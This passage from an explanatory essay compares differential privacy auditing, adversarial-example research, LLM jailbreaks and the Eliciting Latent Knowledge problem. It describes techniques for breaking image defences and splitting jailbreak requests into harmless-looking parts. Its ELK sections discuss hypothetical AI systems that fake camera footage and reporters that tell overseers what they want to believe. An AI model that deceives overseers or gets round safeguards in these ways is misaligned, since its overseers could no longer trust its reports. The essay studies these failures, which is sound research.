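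The auditors also used the fact that the noise is Gaussian. They estimated μ, the single parameter of Gaussian DP, from fairly common errors and converted it to ε. Auditing ε directly depends on very rare outputs. In one comparison, the direct method needed 100 million observations for a tight estimate, while estimating μ first needed 1,000. The table gives results for a large network on CIFAR-10.

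| Proven ε | Measured directly | Measured through the shape of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 5.07 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 13.95 |

A tighter audit also finds smaller bugs. Nasr and colleagues took a program with a stated ε of 1.27 and gradually reduced its noise. Their audit detected the problem when the true ε was 1.57, while older methods missed it even at 2.17. When they clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, the audit measured an ε above 35.

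These attackers see every update. For an attacker who sees only the finished model, the same study measured an ε of about 1.6 on CIFAR-10 at a proven ε of 8. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) got much closer to the proven value in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* by choosing the worst possible starting weights. At a proven ε of 10, they measured 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10, and about 7 on samples of 1,000 records.

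Some of the highest figures may be too high. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that nearly tight audits often rely on statistical shortcuts. One shortcut is to choose the best threshold using the same models that provide the final count. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by discarding their trial models.

Training even two versions of a large model can cost too much. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, therefore put many canaries into a single run. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains one model, and guesses the result of each flip from the model. The auditor may skip the hard ones. If δ is negligible, the number of correct guesses is no higher than it would be if each guess were right independently with probability

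e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

If each record's inclusion in the training data is decided by a fair coin flip, an auditor guessing which records were included can expect to be right at most 73% of the time at ε = 1. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 800 are correct. Taken at face value, 80% accuracy would mean that ε is at least ln(80/20), or about 1.39. After allowing for luck, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.16.

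On CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues measured an ε of 1.8 for training with a proven ε of 4, using an attacker who saw every update. Adding the canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Auditing in a single run takes less compute but gives a looser lower bound on ε. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that, for some algorithms, one-run audits seem to fall short of the true ε however many canaries they use. *UniAud* (2025) warns that they may understate the risk when the auditor sees only the finished model. Newer one-run audits, such as those in *Detectability without Interference* (2026), can get a tighter bound by estimating μ first.

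### Shuffled data and the sampling assumption

The tight audit of 2023 tests the clipping and noise in each step, so it would probably miss a mistake in how a program chooses its batches. The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which the program draws each batch at random, as in step 1 of the algorithm. Most programs shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches, which is faster. Abadi and colleagues did the same in 2016 and wrote that they assumed random sampling "for ease of analysis".

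*How Private are DP-SGD implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) uses a privacy report from Google's TensorFlow Privacy library to show how much the sampling assumption matters. The report covers five passes through 10,000 examples, in batches of 64 with a noise multiplier of 2. It gives an ε of 12.6 if each example appears once per pass, in any order, and 1.2 under Poisson sampling. The first figure allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 295,000, and the second by a factor of 3.3. According to a footnote in the report, training programs don't usually use Poisson sampling, but the true ε for shuffled data is believed to be closer to the lower figure.

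Chua and colleagues proved that this belief is wrong when the noise is low. In their worst case, every gradient is a single number, which is +1 for the target, say Jessie's record, and −1 for every other example. A batch of 64 adds up to −64 without her record, −62 with it, and −63 if a blank has replaced it. With little noise, an attacker can find the unusual batch and see whether its total is −62 or −63, so shuffling hides almost nothing. Under Poisson sampling, the batch sizes in this example vary with a standard deviation of about 8, which hides a difference of 1 or 2.

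The proof gives only a lower limit on ε for shuffled data. For the settings in the library's report, the true ε could be as high as 12.6, so 1.2 is not a proven guarantee. Published results that combine shuffling with Poisson accounting have the same problem, even if no attacker has exploited it.

*Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) offers two remedies. One is a way to run Poisson sampling on datasets too large to fit in memory. The other, balls-and-bins sampling, puts each example into one randomly chosen batch per pass and lets the batch sizes vary. At the same noise level, its accuracy was close to shuffling's, and its privacy guarantee was similar to or better than Poisson sampling's.

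### The gap between proven and measured leakage

When an audit measures 1.6 at a proven ε of 8, either the guarantee is too pessimistic or the attack is too weak.

One argument that the proof is too pessimistic is that most attackers lack the powers it allows them. They can't insert gradients or choose the starting weights, and a company can stop them from seeing the intermediate models by not publishing them. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2021 that better attacks were unlikely to close the gap completely for such attackers. If so, a company that trains for a small proven ε gives up accuracy to stop attacks that nobody can carry out. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that language models trained at ε = 100,000 might be safe in practice, although the formal guarantee is almost meaningless at that value.

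The argument against relying on measured leakage is that attacks keep improving. In one study, a better canary raised the measured ε from 0.04 to 0.46. Some of the strongest attacker powers are realistic in federated learning, because participants see model updates and can send any gradients they choose.

Average results can also hide the people most at risk, as with the "lottery" that publishes a few records in full. If half of 10,000 people were in the training data, an attacker who identifies ten people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest is right only 50.05% of the time. Audits address this by testing unusual examples instead of typical ones. In the 2021 study, an audit that added a random digit to MNIST detected almost nothing, because the digits are so alike. Modi and colleagues used a mislabelled digit and measured an ε of 2.45, against a proven ε of 10.

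Defences without a proof have often failed against new attacks. One such defence, HAMP, hides how confident a model is in its answers. Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack that doesn't use confidence and checks only whether the model correctly labels shifted and flipped copies of an image. The attack detected 28.5% of the mislabelled training images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

One defence lowers the measured ε without changing the proven one. After each pass through the data, it permanently removes the examples in each class that produce the largest gradients. The size of an example's gradient depends only on that example and the model, which is already private. Removing the same number of these examples from two neighbouring datasets therefore leaves datasets that differ by at most one example, so the original proof still applies. At a proven ε of 10, an audit with the canary of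 Jagielski and colleagues measured an ε of 3.46 on MNIST and 2.93 on CIFAR-10 without the defence. With it, both values fell to zero, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

This does not show that the true ε is zero, because the filter removes the kind of unusual examples that auditors use as canaries. Modi and colleagues accept that either the filtered algorithm is more private than its proof shows or auditors need better tests. They tried canaries designed to evade the filter and still measured less leakage than without the filter, but they do not present the measured value as a guarantee against all attacks.

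The evidence suggests that a model leaks less than its proven ε allows if its owner trains it from random weights and releases only the final version. In federated learning, a malicious participant may be able to cause nearly as much leakage as the proven ε allows. A company can reasonably use audits to find bugs and compare settings. But an audit covers only attacks that someone has already tried, so the company should still state the proven ε to the people whose data it uses.

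## Adversarial examples, a precise threat model with less success

Research on adversarial examples has an exact worst-case definition, as differential privacy does, but has achieved much less, so it is a useful test of whether precision alone explains the success of differential privacy. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a neural network mislabel an image it had classified correctly by changing the image so slightly that people saw no difference. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, lists an ordinary network whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images falls from 94.78% to zero under attack.

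### Robustness within a distance

A classifier f is robust at an input x, within distance r, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between two images. Researchers often use the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, three colour values for each of its 1,024 pixels. The usual limit is 8/255 of that range, so an attacker may raise or lower every number by up to 8. That allows up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780, which is far too many to check one by one. The attacker may also read the model's weights.

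The definition resembles differential privacy, with neighbouring images in place of neighbouring datasets. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that they chose this set of changes to capture images that look alike to people, and add that the field would need better measures of similarity. If every image within the limit still shows a horse, "horse" is the right answer for all of them, and a program can count the errors without a person judging each image.

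The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. As Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, this is an average over images, not a worst-case guarantee. Calculating it exactly is infeasible for large networks in general, so researchers estimate it by attacking the model. A better attack might fool the model on more images, so the estimate may be too high but not too low. Privacy audits have the same weakness, but differential privacy also provides a proven bound on the privacy loss.

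### Defences that failed

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), resembles training, but it changes the image to increase the loss instead of changing the weights to reduce it. It calculates how the loss would change with each number in the image, moves every number a small step in the direction that increases the loss, without going past the limit, and repeats this. If a number starts at 120, the step is 2 and the limit is 8, the number might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128, where it has to stop.

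This requires useful slopes. Suppose a defence rounds every number to the nearest multiple of 20 before classifying the image. A small change to 124 leaves the rounded value at 120, so the slope is zero and the attack gets stuck. But changing 129 to 131 still moves the rounded value from 120 to 140, so the adversarial examples still exist even though the attack can't find them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem in seven of nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed, without proof, that their defences were robust against attackers with full access to the model. To get past steps such as rounding, Athalye and colleagues ran the defence as usual but calculated the slopes as if the step weren't there. For defences that altered the image at random, they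 averaged the slopes over many random draws.

These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker. Tested by themselves, four defences had 0% accuracy under attack, and two others had 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that this study and two earlier ones showed to be weaker than reported. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites a later study that broke all 13 defences it examined, which were published between 2018 and 2020. Some of the original papers reported that a defence held up better against attackers who could read the weights than against those who couldn't. Attackers with the weights can do everything the others can, so this result was a warning sign that the attack using the weights had missed adversarial examples that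 existed.

A precise definition let Athalye and colleagues show that the claims were false, but it hadn't stopped researchers from making them. With DP-SGD, a stated ε comes from a proof, though mistakes in the code can make it false. For most of these defences, the only evidence was that the researchers' own attacks had failed.

### Adversarial training

The defence that held up best in the 2018 study was adversarial training, in the version of Mądry and colleagues. It looks for weights θ that make the average loss small even after the attacker has made each image as hard as possible:

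min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change to the image, and L is the loss. In practice, the program attacks each batch of images with PGD and then trains the network on the altered images.

On CIFAR-10, the resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary images and 45.8% of images altered by the strongest attack. With normal training, the same architecture correctly classified 95.2% of ordinary images. Athalye and colleagues later measured 47% accuracy under attack, and RobustBench now lists 44.04%, so the original 45.8% was close to right.

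Mądry and colleagues argued that a network trained this way would resist any attack that relies on gradients. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that it always ended at about the same loss. They accepted that a few images with much higher loss might exist where PGD couldn't find them, but assumed that other gradient-based attacks would miss them too. They compared this to cryptography's assumption that attackers have limited computing power, an assumption that differential privacy doesn't need.

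The best model on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 73.71% under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it using 300 million artificial images and described it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) ranks a different model as the most robust, at 75.28%, but RobustBench lowers that figure to 73.10% because of a stronger attack, which uses a 2018 method of ignoring a step of the defence when computing gradients.

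Adversarial robustness has had less success than differential privacy, even though its models lose less accuracy. Bunzel calculates that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on ordinary images, about six points below the best ordinary model. DP-SGD without public images reaches only 82.5%. But DP-SGD gives every training record the stated protection, while an attacker can still fool the best robust model on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

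More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. In a small experiment, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their labels, including a picture labelled "horse" that no longer looked like one. The definition assumes that small changes never alter the right answer, so a model loses accuracy when it agrees with people about these images.

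### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy can be used to prove robustness instead of testing it. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues describe PixelDP, which treats an image as a dataset and its pixels as the records. One layer of the network adds random noise, and the amount depends on how much a change of size r to the image can affect that layer. The network's scores for any two images within distance r of each other then satisfy the inequality that defines differential privacy.

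Suppose δ is zero and the average score over many runs with fresh noise is 0.9 for "horse" and 0.1 for "deer". After any allowed change, the average score for "horse" is at least 0.9/e^ε and the average for "deer" is at most 0.1 × e^ε. "Horse" is certain to stay ahead if e^(2ε) is less than 9, so ε must be below about 1.1. A correct certificate holds against every attack that makes only allowed changes, including future attacks. The program has to estimate the averages, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong, but more runs reduce that chance.

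Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter tightened this argument in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image itself, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. If the most common label has probability p_A and the next has probability p_B, the result cannot change within a distance of

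r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ from Gaussian DP. The distance here is ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1,

r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The reasoning is the same as for Gaussian DP, with r/σ playing the role of μ. Changing the image by r moves the bell curve of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the probability of "horse" to Φ(1.28 − r/σ) and raises the probability of "deer" to Φ(−1.28 + r/σ). At r = 0.64, both reach 50%. With the same noise and probabilities, the PixelDP argument certifies a distance of only about 0.20, because it describes the noise with a single pair of ε and δ.

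Even a certified distance of 0.64 is too short to cover the attacker on the leaderboard, because changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. It covers a change of about 3/255 to every number. Reaching 0.64 already takes noise with a standard deviation of half the full brightness range, which makes images hard to recognise. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that certified distances are usually smaller than changes people can't see, and that the method needs a lot of computation.

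RobustBench lists one model with a proof for the full 8/255. The proof guarantees 32.24% accuracy under any allowed attack, but the model classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly. Developers therefore must choose between a proof and useful accuracy, whereas DP-SGD can offer both on some tasks.

### Attackers with more freedom

Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether the definition describes a real threat. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. The papers they criticised often mentioned someone altering a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but that person could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind can blow them down.

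Other attackers have more freedom than the definition allows. Malware authors can rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working, and spammers can design an image from scratch. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, since viewers will put up with it. Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it moves most images a large distance from the original. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples, though one comment was that the subject "looks futuristic".

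One reply, made by Rando, Zhang and colleagues in a 2025 position paper now titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, is that resisting small changes is necessary for security but not sufficient. An attacker who can do anything can also make small changes, so a model that fails against those is not secure. This is true, but it doesn't show that the defence is worth using. Gilmer and colleagues note that making a stop-sign detector more robust may not be worthwhile if it lowers ordinary accuracy.

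*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason for the research that doesn't depend on attackers. A model that outperforms people can be reduced to random guessing by small changes to its inputs, which suggests that it makes decisions very differently from people. Robustness then measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy doesn't capture. Gilmer and colleagues accept that such reasons exist, and their criticism is of papers that claim to improve security.

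Critics of differential privacy also complained that its attacker was unrealistic, but its guarantee covers weaker attackers too. The definition of robustness assumes an attacker who can read the model's weights, which most attackers can't, but who can make only small changes to the input. Even a perfect robustness score would give no protection against someone who covers a road sign, because that is a large change.

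### Language models

Rando and colleagues argue that the move to language models has made these problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their main example is jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has tried to block. Harmful content has no formal definition, and a distance limit no longer makes sense. An image attack matters only if the picture still shows the same thing, but instructions for a bomb are harmful whatever the prompt looked like. Some attackers can also retrain the model.

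Without a formal goal, researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an attack has worked. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score and still miss whatever the judge misses. Automated attacks are also less effective on text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. People still found the best jailbreaks by hand. Companies make comparison harder by updating their models without announcing it.

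Machine unlearning is a field that lost its precise definition. Unlearning originally meant removing one training example so that the resulting model was indistinguishable from one that had never seen it, and exact methods exist for this. Developers of language models want to remove whole subjects, such as biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, but nobody can say exactly which training examples that involves.

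The position paper also discusses opposing views. One is that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think robustness has improved on average and little in the worst case.

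They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrow, formal problems. The image results partly support this advice, because a fixed threat model let researchers expose false claims and measure a rise in robust accuracy from 44% to almost 74% in seven years. But the stop-sign example shows that a formal problem can leave out the attacks that matter most, so a precise definition helps security only if it covers what real attackers can do.

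Later work describes similar problems. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that most tests of defences for AI agents use fixed attacks instead of attackers who adapt to the defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence for deployed systems that handle both text and images offers proofs, practical robustness and scalability together.

AI may make weak defences easier to expose. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published image defences without help. One AI agent broke 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of real defences, while a stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. These results are from March 2025, and language models have improved greatly since then.

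## Eliciting latent knowledge and worst-case reasoning in alignment

Research on adversarial examples began with an exact definition that left out many real attacks. Some researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, instead wanted to rule out a danger completely but had no definition of it. A chatbot that flatters users because they rate flattery highly is a small failure of alignment. These researchers worried mainly about a much more capable system that deceives the people in charge of it and resists correction. One such failure could do irreversible harm, so they were not satisfied with a low average failure rate.

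### The security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued for worst-case thinking by comparing AI with computer security. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue about a program that accepts one-kilobyte inputs. Suppose 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible inputs make the program misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs per second would not find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one quickly. Yudkowsky adds that this can happen without an enemy, because any process that searches hard for particular outcomes, including an AI system's search for good plans, can push a program into states its designers never imagined.

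A programmer who fears that someone will steal a file of passwords might encrypt the file and hide the key. Yudkowsky calls this "ordinary paranoia", because it blocks only the attacks the programmer thought of. An intruder who can read the password file can probably read the key too. A better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares it with the stored hash. This system doesn't depend on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

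Yudkowsky recommends writing down the factual assumptions on which a system's safety rests. For a password system, it is better to assume that every password is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2^50 possibilities (about 10^15), and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses, than to assume that "nobody can guess the password", which only restates the desired conclusion. Together, the two assumptions limit the chance of a correct guess to about 1 in 1,100. The limit on guesses can be justified in turn if each connection allows one guess per second and an attacker keeps fewer than 300,000 connections open for less than a month, which keeps the total below about 800 billion. This threat model is precise enough that anyone can dispute the 300,000 and work out what would follow from a different figure.

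The dialogue applies the same approach to AI. Someone had told Yudkowsky that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast overnight. He replied that a safe design should not depend on that guess. The system should measure its own improvement and stop after a fixed amount until a programmer approves more. This precaution is sensible, but it addresses one danger and doesn't define safety. Yudkowsky also attempts a safety argument for a whole neural network, but it is only a template in which training reaches only weights with certain properties P, and no weights with those properties would lead the system to kill its programmers. He doesn't say what P might be, and concedes that the statement needs more work.

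The dialogue also presents this way of thinking as a talent that many people may never acquire. A sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), treats very novel systems as an especially serious case, because their builders can't look up established practices. Differential privacy was novel too, but checking that the Laplace mechanism satisfies it takes only a short proof and no special talent.

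### Different reasons to assume the worst

People who make worst-case assumptions about AI have several different reasons for doing so:

- **Something is searching for the failure.** If an AI system with bad goals proposes plans to ten human reviewers, it will tend to find a plan whose dangers they miss, however rare such plans are.
- **Most of the possibilities are bad.** If most of the models that training could produce are misaligned, training will probably produce one of them. Here the proportions matter, and if half the possible models are safe, the odds may be even.
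- **A pessimistic assumption makes a solution general.** Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that survives this also works when nobody is listening.
- **Effort may matter most if things go badly.** Someone who thinks a disaster unlikely may still prepare for it, because extra work would make little difference otherwise.
- **Many small risks add up.** If 100 independent things could each go wrong with probability 1%, the chance that none of them does is only about 37%.

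These reasons call for different answers to someone who says a scenario is far-fetched. A failure's rarity is a good reason not to worry if only chance could produce it, but offers little reassurance if something is searching for it. Differential privacy assumes the worst both because attackers search for weaknesses and because a guarantee should hold in circumstances that nobody foresaw.

The distinction is harder to apply to neural networks. Gradient descent does not search for models that will deceive people, so a deceptive model that training could produce but almost never does is a small risk. But if training does produce one, that model may actively search for ways past every safeguard.

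### One plausible story is enough

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, turned worst-case thinking into a procedure. *My research methodology* (2021) describes alternating between proposing a training method and looking for a plausible story in which it leads to "egregious misalignment", meaning a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the method, even if the story is unlikely, as long as it doesn't contradict anything known about the world. Christiano also rejects methods that cost far more than ordinary training, because developers might not use them.

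Christiano argues that this demanding standard can make research faster because finding one way for a method to fail is often easier than predicting how it will behave in practice. Researchers can also work with very simple imaginary cases, since the method has to handle those too. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

### The vault and the diamond

The longest example of this procedure comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organisation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices for stopping robbers, which are too complicated for people to operate. An AI system operates them in three steps:

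1. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. A second model, which has learned from human judgements, scores how good the predicted video looks.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best score.

The search might find actions that replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old recording. The predicted video would then look perfect, but the predictor could foresee it only because its internal calculations took the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, and ask how to train the predictor to report it. Extra cameras might help for a while, but the researchers want to avoid an arms race against their own security system.

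"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first proposes adding a "reporter", a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on situations they fully understand, including clumsy thefts by a weak AI, but at least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer.

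| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it after faking the video | No | Yes |

The training data cover only the first two rows, because people would label the third one wrongly. Both reporters therefore get perfect scores, and it isn't clear which one gradient descent would find. If people made any labeling mistakes, the human simulator would score better, since it would copy them. Under the rule, the possibility that training produces a human simulator is enough to reject the method.

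To make such arguments concrete, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, such as "the camera works" and "the video shows a diamond", linked by probabilities. Real neural networks are much messier, but Christiano and colleagues reply that the simple case is at least possible, and that they see no reason why a method that fails there would work in a messier one.

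### Two proposals and their counterexamples

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats research as a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker", who looks for a situation in which that method could fail. To win, the breaker must describe a reporter that gives a clearly false answer to a simple question, even though the model can interpret the question and has the information to answer it correctly.

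One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the data. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses a person could discover. The operator exploits weakness 9, while an observer checks only for weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong in training, while a direct translator gets it right.

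The breaker responds with a better human simulator, which checks for all 100 weaknesses. It makes no mistakes in training, because a person could in principle understand every trick the operator can devise. Later, the AI system fakes the video by exploiting a property of transistors that no human knows about. The reporter finds none of the 100 weaknesses and reports that the diamond is safe. The builder can then give people AI assistants that teach them more science. But gradient descent might still find facts more efficiently than any process that people can follow, so the AI system could still use facts that people don't understand.

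Another proposal leaves the data unchanged and penalises the reporter for using late stages of the predictor's calculation. Suppose the predictor works through events in order. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. A human simulator needs the finished video, because a clue might appear at the end, such as a tear in a fake screen the thief put up. The penalty should therefore favour the direct translator.

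The breaker defeats this proposal by imagining a very competent thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that says "safe" as soon as either the diamond is safe or people will think so can stop earlier than an honest one, so the penalty favours the dishonest reporter. Christiano and colleagues rejected all their proposals in this way, though they thought that some, especially those that limit computation, had made the breaker's task harder.

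### The 2022 prizes

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ELK proposals. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win if it handled the counterexamples ARC had already published, even if ARC then found a new one that it failed on.

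Sam Marks, for example, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. In a series of thefts, a thief might raise a fake screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. A human simulator reports the first nine thefts but then says the diamond is safe, although the tenth theft is almost identical to the ninth. A direct translator reports all ten thefts.

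This proposal needs a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is the change in the predictor's internal state. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that represents the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would change abruptly.

ARC's contest produced many clever partial answers, but no solution and no agreed way to rank them. ARC gave prizes to proposals that failed only under assumptions more pessimistic than those it had already made, and only honourable mentions to proposals that failed under its existing assumptions. It acknowledged making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Most proposals resembled ideas ARC had already considered.

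### Comparison with differential privacy

Both approaches reject a method because of a single bad case, but they specify that case very differently.

| | Differential privacy | Eliciting latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee must cover | Every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs | Every plausible way the predictor might work |
| Adversary | Anyone who sees the output, with any side knowledge and computing power | No one during training; afterwards, a search for plans that score well |
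| Failure | A probability above the limit set by ε and δ | A clearly false answer when the model "knows" a better one |
| How to check a claim | Check the proof, or run an audit that could refute it | Judge whether a failure story is plausible |
| Measure of partial success | ε and δ | None |

The most important gap between differential privacy and ELK is in how they define failure. Differential privacy became achievable when it replaced an absolute promise with a relative one. The ELK report makes a similar concession by asking the reporter only to be as well informed as the predictor, not to be right about the diamond. But differential privacy makes its comparison with an algorithm that someone can run without Jessie's record. The ELK report compares the reporter with what the model knows, and Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge. They instead list signs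 of it, such as predictions that depend on an internal feature that closely tracks whether the diamond is there.

Researchers also have no settled way to decide which stories count as plausible. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in a comment on *My research methodology* how Christiano decides that a story is convincing enough. Christiano replied that a story is basically plausible until someone proves otherwise. Such a proof is sometimes possible. Christiano had rejected one method by imagining an AI system that predicts the world by simulating every atom, which turned out to be impossible because the computer would have to simulate itself. He then changed the story to a system that uses a simpler but unfamiliar model of the world, and the objection to the method survived. Careful people can therefore make progress on a disagreement about a story, but no calculation will settle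 it the way an audit showed that a claimed ε of 0.21 was false.

Eliciting latent knowledge has no measure like ε, which makes it hard to build on partial success. A differentially private algorithm with ε = 8 has a weak guarantee, but researchers can try to reach the same accuracy at ε = 4. A reporter that handles nine counterexamples and fails on the tenth has no comparable score, because nobody knows how many counterexamples there are or how much each one matters.

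### The case for starting without a definition

Christiano accepts that the problem statement is "incredibly imprecise" but defends working on it anyway. Early cryptographers also told stories about how someone might learn part of a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security, a standard for encryption that resembles Dalenius's goal for databases. The researchers who invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why, also began with informal ideas of "cheating" and "learning". On this view, the game of builder and breaker is a way to find a definition, so it is unfair to criticize it for lacking one. Privacy researchers also learned what to define from a decade of failures.

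The comparison is reasonable, but the failures in the ELK report are imagined, whereas those in privacy research, such as the Netflix release, actually happened. The imagined failures are a guide to what a definition must exclude only if the imagined models resemble real ones. Christiano and colleagues answer that evidence from real failures may come too late, because a method may work well until AI systems can outwit people and then fail before anyone has time to replace it.

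The main objection is that the rule rejects methods that might work in practice. If training on easy questions produced a direct translator 99 times out of 100, the rule would still reject it, just as it would a method that always fails. That makes sense if something is steering training towards the human simulator, but gradient descent doesn't select for dishonest reporters as such. If human simulators are rare, researchers would do better to measure how rare they are. Critics of differential privacy similarly object that it guards against improbable attackers, but an organisation that finds the guarantee too restrictive can loosen it gradually by choosing a larger ε, which the ELK rule doesn't allow.

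Christiano concedes much of this. In 2021 he saw perhaps a 50% chance that theory would yield no big insights and only experiments would matter, and he recommended pursuing theory and experiments at the same time. The ELK report also acknowledges that training on easy questions might be enough. The research group EleutherAI has studied the problem experimentally. Its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* starts from the most common practice, simply asking a model what it thinks.

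### From stories to theorems

ARC's later work has moved towards mathematical statements. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, studies heuristic arguments, which give a best guess where no proof is available. These arguments assume that events are independent until someone points out a connection, which then changes the estimate.

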